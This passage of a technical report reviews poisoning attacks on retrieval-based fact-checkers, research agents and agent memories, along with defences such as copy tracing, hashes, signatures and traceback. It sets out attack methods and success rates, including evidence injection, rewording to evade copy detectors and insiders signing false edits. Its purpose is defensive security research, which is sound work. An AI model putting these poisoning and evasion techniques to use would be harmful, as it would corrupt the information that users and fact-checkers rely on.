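The collections are independent with respect to this statement if P(E | K) = P(E), meaning that the falsehood is equally likely to appear in the evidence whether or not it is in the knowledge base. Suppose P(K) and P(E) are both one in 1,000. If the collections are independent, the probability that the falsehood is in both is one in a million. If the knowledge base copied the statement from the evidence, P(E | K) is 1, and the falsehood gets through as often as it would with no check.

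The knowledge base and the evidence collection are independent only if no attacker can write to both and neither takes the fact from the other or from a shared source. Suppose an online encyclopaedia gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened, and an attacker changes this to 1923. A travel site, a quiz site and a local blog copy the entry, and so does the program that fills the knowledge base. When the fact-checker searches for the stored claim, it finds three websites that give 1923 and returns "supported". Excluding the encyclopaedia from the search would not help, because the three copies would remain. The builder's report in the county archive still gives 1932, but it helps only if the checker finds it.

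*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) contains a usable test of whether sources are independent. The test traces each source's support for a claim to its origin, called the evidence root, and groups the sources by root. Reposts, paraphrases without new fact-gathering and several channels of one organisation all share a root, so the three websites in the example count as one source.

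One original source can be enough if it belongs to the body that decides the fact. The IRS announces the standard deduction, so ten news reports that repeat the amount add little to the IRS's own page. That page is a useful check because someone who can edit the operator's knowledge base cannot also edit the IRS website.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-identical text and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and so missed many matching articles. Most of the copies came from news agencies or from newspapers with the same owner.

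They also asked language models to judge false claims about invented people, about whom the models had no prior knowledge. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims when given a single news report and 71% when given three identical reprints from different outlets. For phi4, the figure rose from 21% to 90%. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 64% to 76%, an inconclusive change, but it accepted every claim when the three reports were worded differently. Websites that reword the altered bridge entry could therefore mislead Gemini more often than exact copies would.

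### ADMIT

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ADMIT*, tested an attack that adds false passages to the collection a fact-checker searches, leaving the genuine evidence in place. The attacker tries to change a verdict from "supported" to "refuted", or the reverse, without access to the checker's retriever or language model. The added passages are short and fluent, and many resemble news reports.

The team used 100 claims from each of four benchmarks: FEVER (general knowledge), SciFact (science), Climate-FEVER (climate) and HealthVer (health). They tested 11 language models and four retrievers, injecting one to five passages per claim.

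The headline result is an average ASR of 86% with less than one poisoned passage per million. That proportion applies only to FEVER and Climate-FEVER, which each have 5.4 million passages. SciFact has 5,183, so five false passages are about 0.1% of it. The 86% also appears to come from runs in which the attacker injected five passages and the checker read five. Since the retriever found nearly all the injected passages, the checker would have received little genuine evidence.

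The runs with ten retrieved passages are more informative, because at least half were genuine. With five injected passages, the attack reversed 80% of the verdicts from open models, 67% from reasoning models and 65% from commercial ones. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for GPT-4o in this setting, with three defences that combine the evidence in different ways.

| | FEVER | HealthVer | SciFact | Climate-FEVER |
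|---|---|---|---|---|
| One injected passage, no defence | 44% | 21% | 48% | 40% |
| Five injected passages, no defence | 63% | 59% | 82% | 67% |
| Five, with a vote by each passage | 93% | 78% | 98% | 87% |
| Five, with a vote by groups of similar passages | 54% | 43% | 52% | 48% |
| Five, merged with the model's own knowledge | 33% | 47% | 62% | 43% |

Voting passage by passage made results worse on every benchmark. A likely reason is that each injected passage addresses the claim directly, while a genuine one may cover only part of it and yield no usable vote. Grouping the passages first helped, but the attack still reversed about half of the verdicts.

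The other defences did little. A perplexity filter performed worse than chance because the false passages tended to be more predictable than the genuine ones. A fake-news classifier labelled nearly all the false passages as real. Agents that planned their own searches remained vulnerable, and attack success rates against them rose from 37–65% to 88–94% as the team injected more passages.

The model's prior knowledge made a large difference. The ASR was 52% for claims on which the model's own verdict, the evidence and the correct label agreed, but 98% for claims that neither the model nor the evidence could settle. Claims about a fact that has just changed may fall into the second group for a while.

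The checker had to judge the claim that Amsterdam is not the capital of the Netherlands. It rejected passages that simply asserted this, but accepted the claim after reading a passage that acknowledged that Amsterdam is the constitutional capital and described The Hague, where the government sits, as the de facto capital.

### Fact-checkers that ask their own questions

Some fact-checkers split a claim into smaller questions and search for evidence on each. This gives them some protection, because a false document written about the whole claim may not answer any of them. *FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reports that PoisonedRAG reversed 57% of a simple fact-checker's verdicts by adding false documents equal to 8% of the collection. It reversed 42% for DEFAME and 45% for InFact, two systems that ask their own questions.

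He and colleagues then designed an attack on such systems that spreads false evidence across the smaller questions. They tested it on AVeriTeC claims that each system had judged correctly before the attack. Each claim had its own collection of web documents, with an average of about 823, so a poisoning rate of 1% means about eight false documents. Both the attack and the fact-checkers used GPT-4o-mini.

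| | DEFAME | InFact |
|---|---|---|
| Claims tested | 269 | 274 |
| Verdicts reversed, 1% poisoning | 42% | 46% |
| Verdicts reversed, 8% poisoning | 64% | 60% |
| Any wrong verdict, 1% poisoning | 56% | 65% |
| Verdicts reversed, 1% poisoning, claim reworded | 39% | 39% |
| Verdicts reversed, 1% poisoning, cluster filter | 26% | 27% |

False documents made up a much larger share of the evidence the fact-checkers retrieved than the poisoning rate would suggest. At a poisoning rate of 1%, they made up 65% of the evidence retrieved by DEFAME and 25% of that retrieved by InFact.

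The cluster filter, which TrustRAG also uses, was the most effective of the three defences. It worked better against PoisonedRAG than against the new attack, probably because the new attack's documents are more varied. Against PoisonedRAG, it cut the ASR on DEFAME from 34% to 10%. But 47% of DEFAME's verdicts were still wrong in some way with the filter on. The comparison did not test the filter on clean evidence, so some of these errors may come from the filter removing good documents. For the third defence, a perplexity filter, the team compared scores without setting a threshold, and the scores of clean and false documents overlapped heavily.

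The attacker in this study first submits the claim and reads the fact-checker's explanation of its verdict. The explanation shows which evidence matters most, and using it raised the ASR by up to 12.4 percentage points. A public fact-checking service has good reasons to publish its explanations, but a checker that only protects a company's knowledge base can limit them to reviewers.

Both studies used older language models, and newer ones may resist these attacks better. Both attacks also add new documents, whereas a genuine source with a few altered details could mislead a checker differently.

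### Altered evidence in four languages

Radhika Shah tested altered evidence in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (November 2026). She took 190 claims in each of English, German, Greek and Romanian, and used professional fact-checking articles as evidence after removing sentences that gave away the verdict. She then damaged the evidence in four ways, each at a 40% and a 70% level:

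- A misleading edit replaces elements in the sentences most similar to the claim.
- A targeted drop deletes those sentences.
- A random drop deletes sentences chosen at random.
- A replacement mix swaps sentences for unrelated ones in the same language.

A program found the sentences most similar to the claim by comparing embeddings. Shah does not specify which elements she replaced or how much of a sentence could change, so some edits may have changed more than a number or name.

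Altering the most relevant sentences did much more damage than deleting them. Targeted drops at the 40% level lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on English claims from 80% to 56%, while misleading edits lowered it to 22% at the same level and to 17% at the 70% level. A checker that loses evidence can report insufficient evidence, but altered evidence may support a confident wrong verdict.

Shah told the models to base their verdicts on the evidence, and a model that follows altered evidence will reach the wrong answer, so the fall to 22% is not simply a failure of reasoning. Training a verdict model to read more closely, as Aarnes and Setty did, would not fix this.

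Misleading edits did the most damage in every language. Targeted drops usually came next, followed by random drops and then replacement mixes. In German, at the 40% level, misleading edits reduced Llama's accuracy from 71% to 31%, while random drops reduced it to 49% and replacement mixes to 67%. The ordering means less in Greek and Romanian, where Llama was right on only 25% and 18% of the claims before any damage.

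The scoring also limits what the study can show. None of the claims were labelled "supported", and only a verdict of "refuted" counted as correct. The German percentages correspond to whole numbers of claims out of 190, but only 109 German claims were labelled "refuted", so the figures may include verdicts on other claims. This matters less in English, where 181 of the 190 claims were labelled "refuted". Shah tested two small models, and larger ones might notice contradictions between an altered sentence and the rest of an article.

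### Live search and pages that anyone can edit

A checker that searches the live web instead of a fixed collection can still be poisoned if an attacker can predict which pages it will read. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found that the choice of pages is often predictable for research agents, programs that run many web searches for a question and write a report with citations. Across 176 questions on 11 topics, between 17% and 23% of the pages that three open systems retrieved came from sites where users write the content, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. The same pages kept appearing for different questions, and one system retrieved a single YouTube video for 11 questions that compared products.

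The team simulated an attack by changing search results before they reached the agent, without altering any real page. They added about 13 words to the search summary of one frequently retrieved page, recommending an invented product or business. The page came up in 57% to 76% of the runs, depending on the system, and 22% to 37% of all reports mentioned the invented name. Among only the runs in which the page came up, the range was 38% to 51%, which is the figure in the paper's abstract. When the agents read whole discussion threads, the added text was at most 4% of what they retrieved, and 30% to 53% of the exposed reports still repeated the name.

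These experiments tested recommendations, and no source contradicted the invented names. A fact-checker looking up the standard deduction, by contrast, should find official pages that contradict a false amount. Weight-loss supplements, a topic where Zhang and colleagues suggest that health authorities dominate the results, had almost no recurring user-written pages. Live search is weakest as evidence where such authoritative pages are scarce. More searches give little protection there because they tend to lead back to the same few editable pages.

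Commercial agents differ widely in how often they cite user-written pages, which made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports but only 0.4% (3 of 748) in OpenAI Deep Research's. The team could not test the attack on either system without putting false content on the real web.

### Restricting or weighting the sources

An operator can limit the evidence to curated sources that outsiders cannot edit. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight user-written sites for one of the open systems, the average number of sources per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. The reports' average quality, scored by a language model on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 4.30 to 4.26. The team still concludes that blocking harms the reports, arguing that such scores don't capture the value of first-hand experience. First-hand experience matters for restaurant tips but much less for checking a tax amount.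 A fact-checker would lose more from the blocking of Wikipedia, which is one of the eight sites and the only source of evidence in FEVER.

Weighting sources by credibility keeps more of them available than excluding the less credible ones. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that differed in one value, such as a fictional person's date of birth, and attributed each table to an invented source. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. But repeating the information from a less credible source could reverse the preference. Extra training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

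A document's weight has to depend on where the operator fetched it, because a false passage can name a news agency, as one of the examples in ADMIT does. Wu and colleagues did not test whether publisher and date information would stop their attack, so it is not known how much weighting documents would help against it.

### Tracing copies to a common origin

Removing copies stops one source from counting several times. Metales and colleagues linked near-identical reports into chains and showed the model only the earliest report in each chain. In a simulated news stream, this lowered four models' acceptance rates for copied false claims by 10 to 24 percentage points. Their acceptance rates for true claims fell by at most 4.2 points on average.

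Leaving out the model and simply requiring two separate chains worked badly. The detector recognised 92% of lightly edited copies, so with ten copies the chance that it missed at least one was

1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 0.57

A missed copy looks like a second source, and the rule accepted 57% of the copied false claims.

Rewording defeats a detector that compares text. When three language models each rewrote 200 articles, it recognised none of the 600 results. Metales and colleagues therefore also compared the names, dates, numbers and quotations in two reports:

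N(r | o) = |E(r) \ E(o)| / |E(r)|

Here E(r) is the set of such items in the later report r, and E(o) is the set in the earlier report o. N is the share of items in the later report that are not in the earlier one, and a report with N below 0.4 counts as a copy. If a website's page on the bridge contains ten items, eight of them from the encyclopaedia entry, N is 0.2 and the page counts as a copy. A page based on the county archive might share only four of its ten items with the entry, so its N would be 0.6.

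This test caught 91% of the articles that phi4 had rewritten and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. On 15,084 real articles with inserted claims, phi4 accepted between 57% and 67% of the false claims without the detectors. With both detectors running, it accepted 9% for copies, 14% for rewrites, and 34% for rewrites with invented details added. But the test detected only 17% of the reports that journalists had written from a shared source, because journalists usually add names and figures of their own. It also cannot link websites that agree on a falsehood without copying each other, a problem Metales and colleagues leave open.

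Tracing copies protects against only some small edits. If an attacker publishes a copy of a genuine page with one number changed, the detector should link the two and keep the older, correct page. If the attacker edits the original page instead, the page may keep its old publication date, and the system will then select the false version.

### Abstaining when sources conflict

A fact-checker can also decline to give a verdict when sources disagree, but this helps only when the search also finds a source with the true value. It doesn't help in the bridge example if every page the checker finds gives 1923, because the sources then agree.

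Even then, telling a model to abstain is unreliable. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested three small models that were explicitly told to abstain when the evidence was inadequate. They answered at most 3% of the questions when the answer was missing, but between 13.6% and 74.3% when a fluent passage supported a wrong answer. Schuster and colleagues included "Can't be answered" as an option when two tables conflicted, but most models seldom chose it. The problem may be smaller in the strongest current models, which neither study tested.

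A separate program could compare the verdicts from different evidence roots and abstain when they conflict. It would need to distinguish conflicting evidence from insufficient evidence, since a conflict may be a sign of poisoning. The method in *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025) tries to make this distinction. Among the AVeriTeC claims on which it correctly abstained, it mislabelled 14.3% of the conflicts as insufficient evidence and 18.7% of the insufficient-evidence cases as conflicts.

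Abstention also lets attackers suppress true statements. If any disagreement blocks a verdict, one false web page can stop the checker from confirming the correct standard deduction. An operator can reduce this risk by counting a conflict only when the sources have similar authority, so that an anonymous page cannot block a figure published by the IRS.

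## Checking a document's origin and history of changes

An operator who keeps the approved version of a document can compare the stored text with it to find every changed word. This requires no outside evidence, so it works even when no website covers the subject or an attacker has poisoned the websites that do. The operator can also check the document's provenance, the record of where it came from and who has handled it since, but neither check tests whether the document is true.

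### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short string called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash. An attacker who wanted a false passage with the same hash as the true one would have to try about 2²⁵⁶ versions, which no computer can do.

If an attacker changes $15,000 to $15,500 in the tax passage, only two bits of the passage change in the usual encoding. The hashes of the original and edited passages will still differ in about 128 of their 256 bits, as many as the hashes of two unrelated texts. The embeddings of the two passages are almost identical, with a similarity of about 0.999. A hash check also needs no threshold, because it only tests whether two hashes are identical.

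The hash doesn't show what changed or how much the change matters. An extra space alters it as much as a false amount does, so operators usually standardise spaces and line breaks before computing it. Standardising too much can hide an edit. For example, if the program also removed punctuation, "$1,500" and "$15.00" would both become "$1500".

A hash also says nothing about who wrote the text, and an attacker who can edit a passage may be able to replace a hash stored beside it. A digital signature addresses both problems. The publisher signs the document d with a private key that nobody else has, and anyone can check the signature σ with the matching public key:

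σ = Sign(k_private, d)

Verify(k_public, d, σ) = yes or no

If someone without the private key changes the amount, the old signature no longer fits the text, and they cannot make a new one.

### From signed entry to a reviewer

With signed entry, the system checks each document's signature when it arrives and rejects any document without a valid one. This blocks documents from unknown sources, but it also blocks most legitimate web pages, because few publishers sign their text. A knowledge base that draws on the open web therefore needs a separate way to admit unsigned documents.

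The publisher's signature covers the whole document, so it cannot verify the separate passages that the system stores. After splitting the document, the operator has to record a hash for each passage, preferably in a separate system that the document's editors cannot change. Recomputing a hash takes well under a millisecond, so the program can do it whenever the retriever fetches a passage. If the result differs from the recorded hash, the program quarantines the passage and restores the approved text.

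Checking passages one at a time cannot reveal that a passage has disappeared. If an attacker deletes the page on itemised deductions, every remaining passage still matches its hash. The operator can detect the deletion by also computing a hash of the full list of hashes:

R = H(h₁ ‖ h₂ ‖ … ‖ hₙ)

Here hᵢ is the hash of passage i, and ‖ means joining strings end to end. Adding, deleting or reordering passages changes R.

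An attacker can also restore an old version of a document. Suppose the IRS signed its announcements. After July 2025, an attacker could replace the page that gives $15,750 with the genuine page from October 2024, which gives $15,000 and has a valid signature. To detect this, the operator's protected record must identify the current version.

When a document changes through the normal channel, the operator can compare the old and new versions word by word. This comparison exposes all five edits to the tax passage from earlier in the report, including the vague "that benefit" and the missing sentence about itemised deductions, both of which a fact-checker would pass. But it shows an attacker's change from $15,000 to $15,500 in the same way as a correct change from $15,000 to $15,750, so someone still has to decide which is right.

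### Expected update dates

RAGShield's calendar of expected updates can help with that decision. Besides the IRS amounts, it covers the Social Security adjustment, due in October, and the federal poverty guidelines, due in January or February. A change at any other time raises an alarm, as does a document that refers to an outdated tax year.

Patil guarantees that the tracker will flag any scheduled amount that changes outside its window. This follows directly from the rule, but it doesn't indicate how many alarms will be false, as the one in July 2025 would have been.

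In the test on synthetic documents, the tracker alone caught 22 of 100 attacks, mostly ones that used outdated amounts. If the tracker worked as described, the other 78 must have fallen inside a window or involved amounts with no schedule. An attacker who knows the calendar can wait for October, when hundreds of legitimate changes arrive together and reviewers have the least time for each. The calendar also doesn't help the shop, whose manager can change the return period on any day.

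### What signed entry did in RAGShield

The first version of RAGShield relied much more on provenance. It checked each new document's hash and signature, then ran the embedding checks described earlier. Patil tested it on 500 passages, and it blocked all the documents that outsiders injected. This result was almost certain in advance, because the system refused documents without a valid signature and the outsiders had none. Patil also simulated the signatures and the rival defences, so the experiment does not show how the system would perform if a key were stolen or how it would compare with the actual rival software.

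Attacks by insiders succeeded more often, at 8% to 11% when the system checked only signatures. Replacing stored documents with the altered copies described earlier succeeded 17.5% of the time. RAGShield did not check those copies, so this attack faced no defence.

Patil proposes storing a hash of each approved document to catch such replacements, but did not test this. It would almost certainly have worked in this experiment if the insider could not also update the stored hashes, because every altered copy would have had a new hash.

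### An insider with a valid key

An insider who is allowed to publish can get around both signatures and stored hashes. Patil puts this as a proposition about any defence that checks only provenance:

ASR(insider, provenance check) = ASR(insider, no defence)

In the proof, the insider changes the number and signs the new version with their own valid key, and the system accepts it. The same thing happens if an attacker takes over a trusted publisher's systems. Patil cites the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which intruders hid malicious code in software updates that the company then signed and sent to its customers.

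The operator can make this harder by requiring a second person to approve each changed value. In the shop, the manager might propose a new return period and the legal team might approve it. A lone insider would then need an accomplice, or a colleague who approves changes without reading them. The history of changes also helps after an attack because it links the false value to an account and lets the operator check everything else that account has edited.

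### Sources that were already false

A stored hash can only reveal changes made after the operator approved the text. If an attacker altered the source before then, the hash will match the false version, and the system will raise an alarm when someone corrects it.

Patil's later version tests a poisoned starting point, but only for the registry of numbers, not the hashes. Each amount had three sources. RAGShield's detection rate stayed at 83.3% when one source was poisoned, rose to 87.5% with two, and fell to 45.8% with all three. The rise with two poisoned sources is not an improvement. Patil explains that the sources disagreed more often, which set off more alarms, and that the system may then have flagged the correct value.

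Public sources contain many errors even without an attack. *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia* (Bayer, 2025) reports on a study which estimated that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia are inconsistent. Most of these are probably honest mistakes, but an operator who copies Wikipedia and records hashes of the copy will still preserve them.

The longer a deliberate false edit survives, the more likely an operator is to copy it. In *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia*, Magnus (2008) tested how long such edits last by adding small false statements to articles about philosophers. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *48 hours on wikipedia* (2008), editors corrected between a third and a half of them within 48 hours and marked some others as needing a citation. The median response time was 2 hours and 15 minutes, which must refer only to the statements that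 editors dealt with. The statements that Magnus lists as "not fixed" in *Fibs in the Wikipedia* include the claims that Bertrand Russell published poetry under the name Christian Bellows and that Descartes was briefly a Freemason. Both are specific, plausible and hard to disprove without reading a biography.

Magnus (2023) repeated the experiment in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* and got "surprisingly similar" results, even though Wikipedia and its community had changed a lot in the meantime.

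An earlier test had a more reassuring result. Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006) describes how Alexander Halavais, a professor, added obscure false claims, such as that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse for four years. Volunteers removed all of them within three hours. The results may differ because editors who find a bad edit often check the same user's other changes, so one discovery can expose the rest. Magnus tried to prevent this, as a careful attacker would, so his figures are the better guide to how such an attack would fare.

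These times matter because an operator copies pages at intervals. If the operator copies each page once a day, a false edit that lasts 2 hours and 15 minutes has a 2.25/24, or about 9%, chance of being copied. An edit that lasts longer than a day is certain to be copied. The operator could instead accept a change only after it has stayed on the page for 48 hours. On Magnus's figures, this would keep out a third to a half of the false statements, but the rest would be admitted two days late, as would correct updates.

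A few false edits last for years. According to Wikipedia's article about itself, a student added an invented nickname, "Brazilian aardvark", to the article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, in 2008. The name stayed there for six years and spread to hundreds of websites, several newspapers and some university press books. Wikipedia later cited one of the newspapers as a source for it. By then, an operator checking the name against outside sources would have found many that seemed to confirm it.

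A text can also become unreliable without changing. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* reports that editors took a median of nearly four years to correct citations of retracted scientific papers. In the physical sciences, the median was 228 days. Until editors corrected a passage, it would still have matched its hash. Operators therefore need to recheck important passages when their sources change, as well as when the passages do.

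### Frequent changes and the reviewer's time

Hashes work best on documents that rarely change, such as a law or a staff handbook. A price list or news page changes every day, so the alarm will go off daily whether or not anyone has tampered with the page. The operator can hash the stable parts of such a page separately, or accept daily updates to the prices and send any other change to a reviewer.

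Even then, there may be too much to review. If 1,000 passages change each day and a reviewer spends two minutes on each, the work takes about 33 hours a day, or more than four full-time employees. The operator could limit review to changed amounts. In the IRS publications Patil used, 674 of the 2,742 passages, or 25%, contained a dollar amount or percentage that RAGShield could extract. At the same proportion, reviewers would see at most 250 of the 1,000 changes, which would take about eight hours. But they would miss edits that leave the amounts unchanged, such as changing "cannot" to "can" or deleting a condition.

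Wikipedia's volunteers face the same problem on a much larger scale. Stanford FSI's *Inauthentic Editing* describes them as "spread thin" over six million pages and expects some deliberate manipulation to get past them. In a comment at PLOS ONE, researchers who had studied seven Wikipedia pages wrote that editors quickly reverse most large changes, while subtle ones sometimes last for hours or days. Most changes to a company's knowledge base will be made in good faith, and a reviewer who approves hundreds of them in a row may well approve a false one too.

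### Tracing a wrong answer back to its source

If a false passage gets through, the operator can still look for it after someone complains. Zhang, Liu and colleagues built RAGForensics to do this (*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2025). It starts with a question and the wrong answer a user reported. The system fetches the top five passages for the question, and a language model judges whether each one would lead to the reported answer, without considering whether that answer is true. RAGForensics removes the passages that would, fetches replacements, and repeats the process until it has five that wouldn't.

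The team tested it on three attacks and three question sets, with 50 successful attacks for each combination. In most tests, the attacker injected five false passages per question. The table covers the version of PoisonedRAG that works without access to the retriever. The last two rows show results for a simpler method, in which the answering model lists the passages it used.

| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
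|---|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics: passages classified correctly | 99.6% | 97.4% | 98.4% |
| RAGForensics: clean passages wrongly flagged | 0.8% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| RAGForensics: poisoned passages missed | 0.0% | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| Model's explanation: passages classified correctly | 90.3% | 87.5% | 83.4% |
| Model's explanation: poisoned passages missed | 19.4% | 22.5% | 33.3% |

Across all nine combinations, RAGForensics wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the clean passages and missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned ones. Attackers who knew about RAGForensics tried to mislead its judging model by adding the correct answer to their passages, or by claiming that the passages led to that answer. It still missed at most 4.7% of the poisoned passages.

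The team tested only injected documents, but the method should also find many edits that change facts. If the handbook says 14 days and a customer reports "14 days" as wrong, the edited passage clearly supports the reported answer, so its fluency and close resemblance to the original do not matter. A dropped condition would be harder to trace, because the shortened tax passage does not state that filers can take both deductions.

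The main weakness is that someone has to notice the error. A customer who reads "14 days" has no reason to doubt it, and the shop may learn of the mistake only from a customer who remembers the old rule. Zhang and colleagues also limit RAGForensics to attacks meant to produce a particular wrong answer, because random wrong answers provide too little information.

An attacker could also falsely report the correct answer, "30 days", as wrong. The judging model does not assess whether a passage is true, so it will flag the genuine handbook. RAGForensics checks whether an error came from the model rather than the documents by removing the suspect passages and asking the question again. If the answer stays the same, it treats the report as harmless. Here the answer would probably change to "I don't know", which would make the report look like evidence of an attack. An operator should therefore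 confirm the error before deleting anything. Even when the report is genuine, deleting the edited handbook removes the only passage about returns. With a history of changes, the operator can restore the 30-day version instead.

### Conflicting memories in AI agents

Some AI agents write to their own knowledge base. They store notes about a user's preferences and earlier tasks and use them in later sessions, so a false note from one web page can influence answers weeks later. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, a 2026 proposal from the security company Forcepoint, Faizan suggests comparing each new note with the ones the agent already has.

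In the example, the agent has a stored memory that the company books travel through its own portal. It then reads a web page that names a different firm as the official provider. The proposed system keeps the old memory, adds 40 points to the new one's risk score, and holds the new one until the user confirms it. Other signs, such as an unfamiliar web address or a change to payment details, also add points. Faizan also suggests recording each memory's origin and every later change.

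Forcepoint sells security products, and the proposal includes no measurements of missed attacks or false alarms. The accompanying demonstration program leaves out the conflict check. It gives a memory 25 points for containing a word such as "support" and another 25 if the user has not confirmed it, and it blocks any memory with 50 points or more. It would therefore block a genuine but unconfirmed note that a user prefers the company's support line to email.

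The conflict check is sensible when the agent already has the right value and the user knows which one is correct. It cannot help with the first memory on a subject, because there is nothing to compare it with. It would also miss an attacker's direct edit to a stored memory, because the edit would overwrite the true version and leave no conflict. Detecting such an edit requires a protected history or a stored hash, as it does for the handbook.
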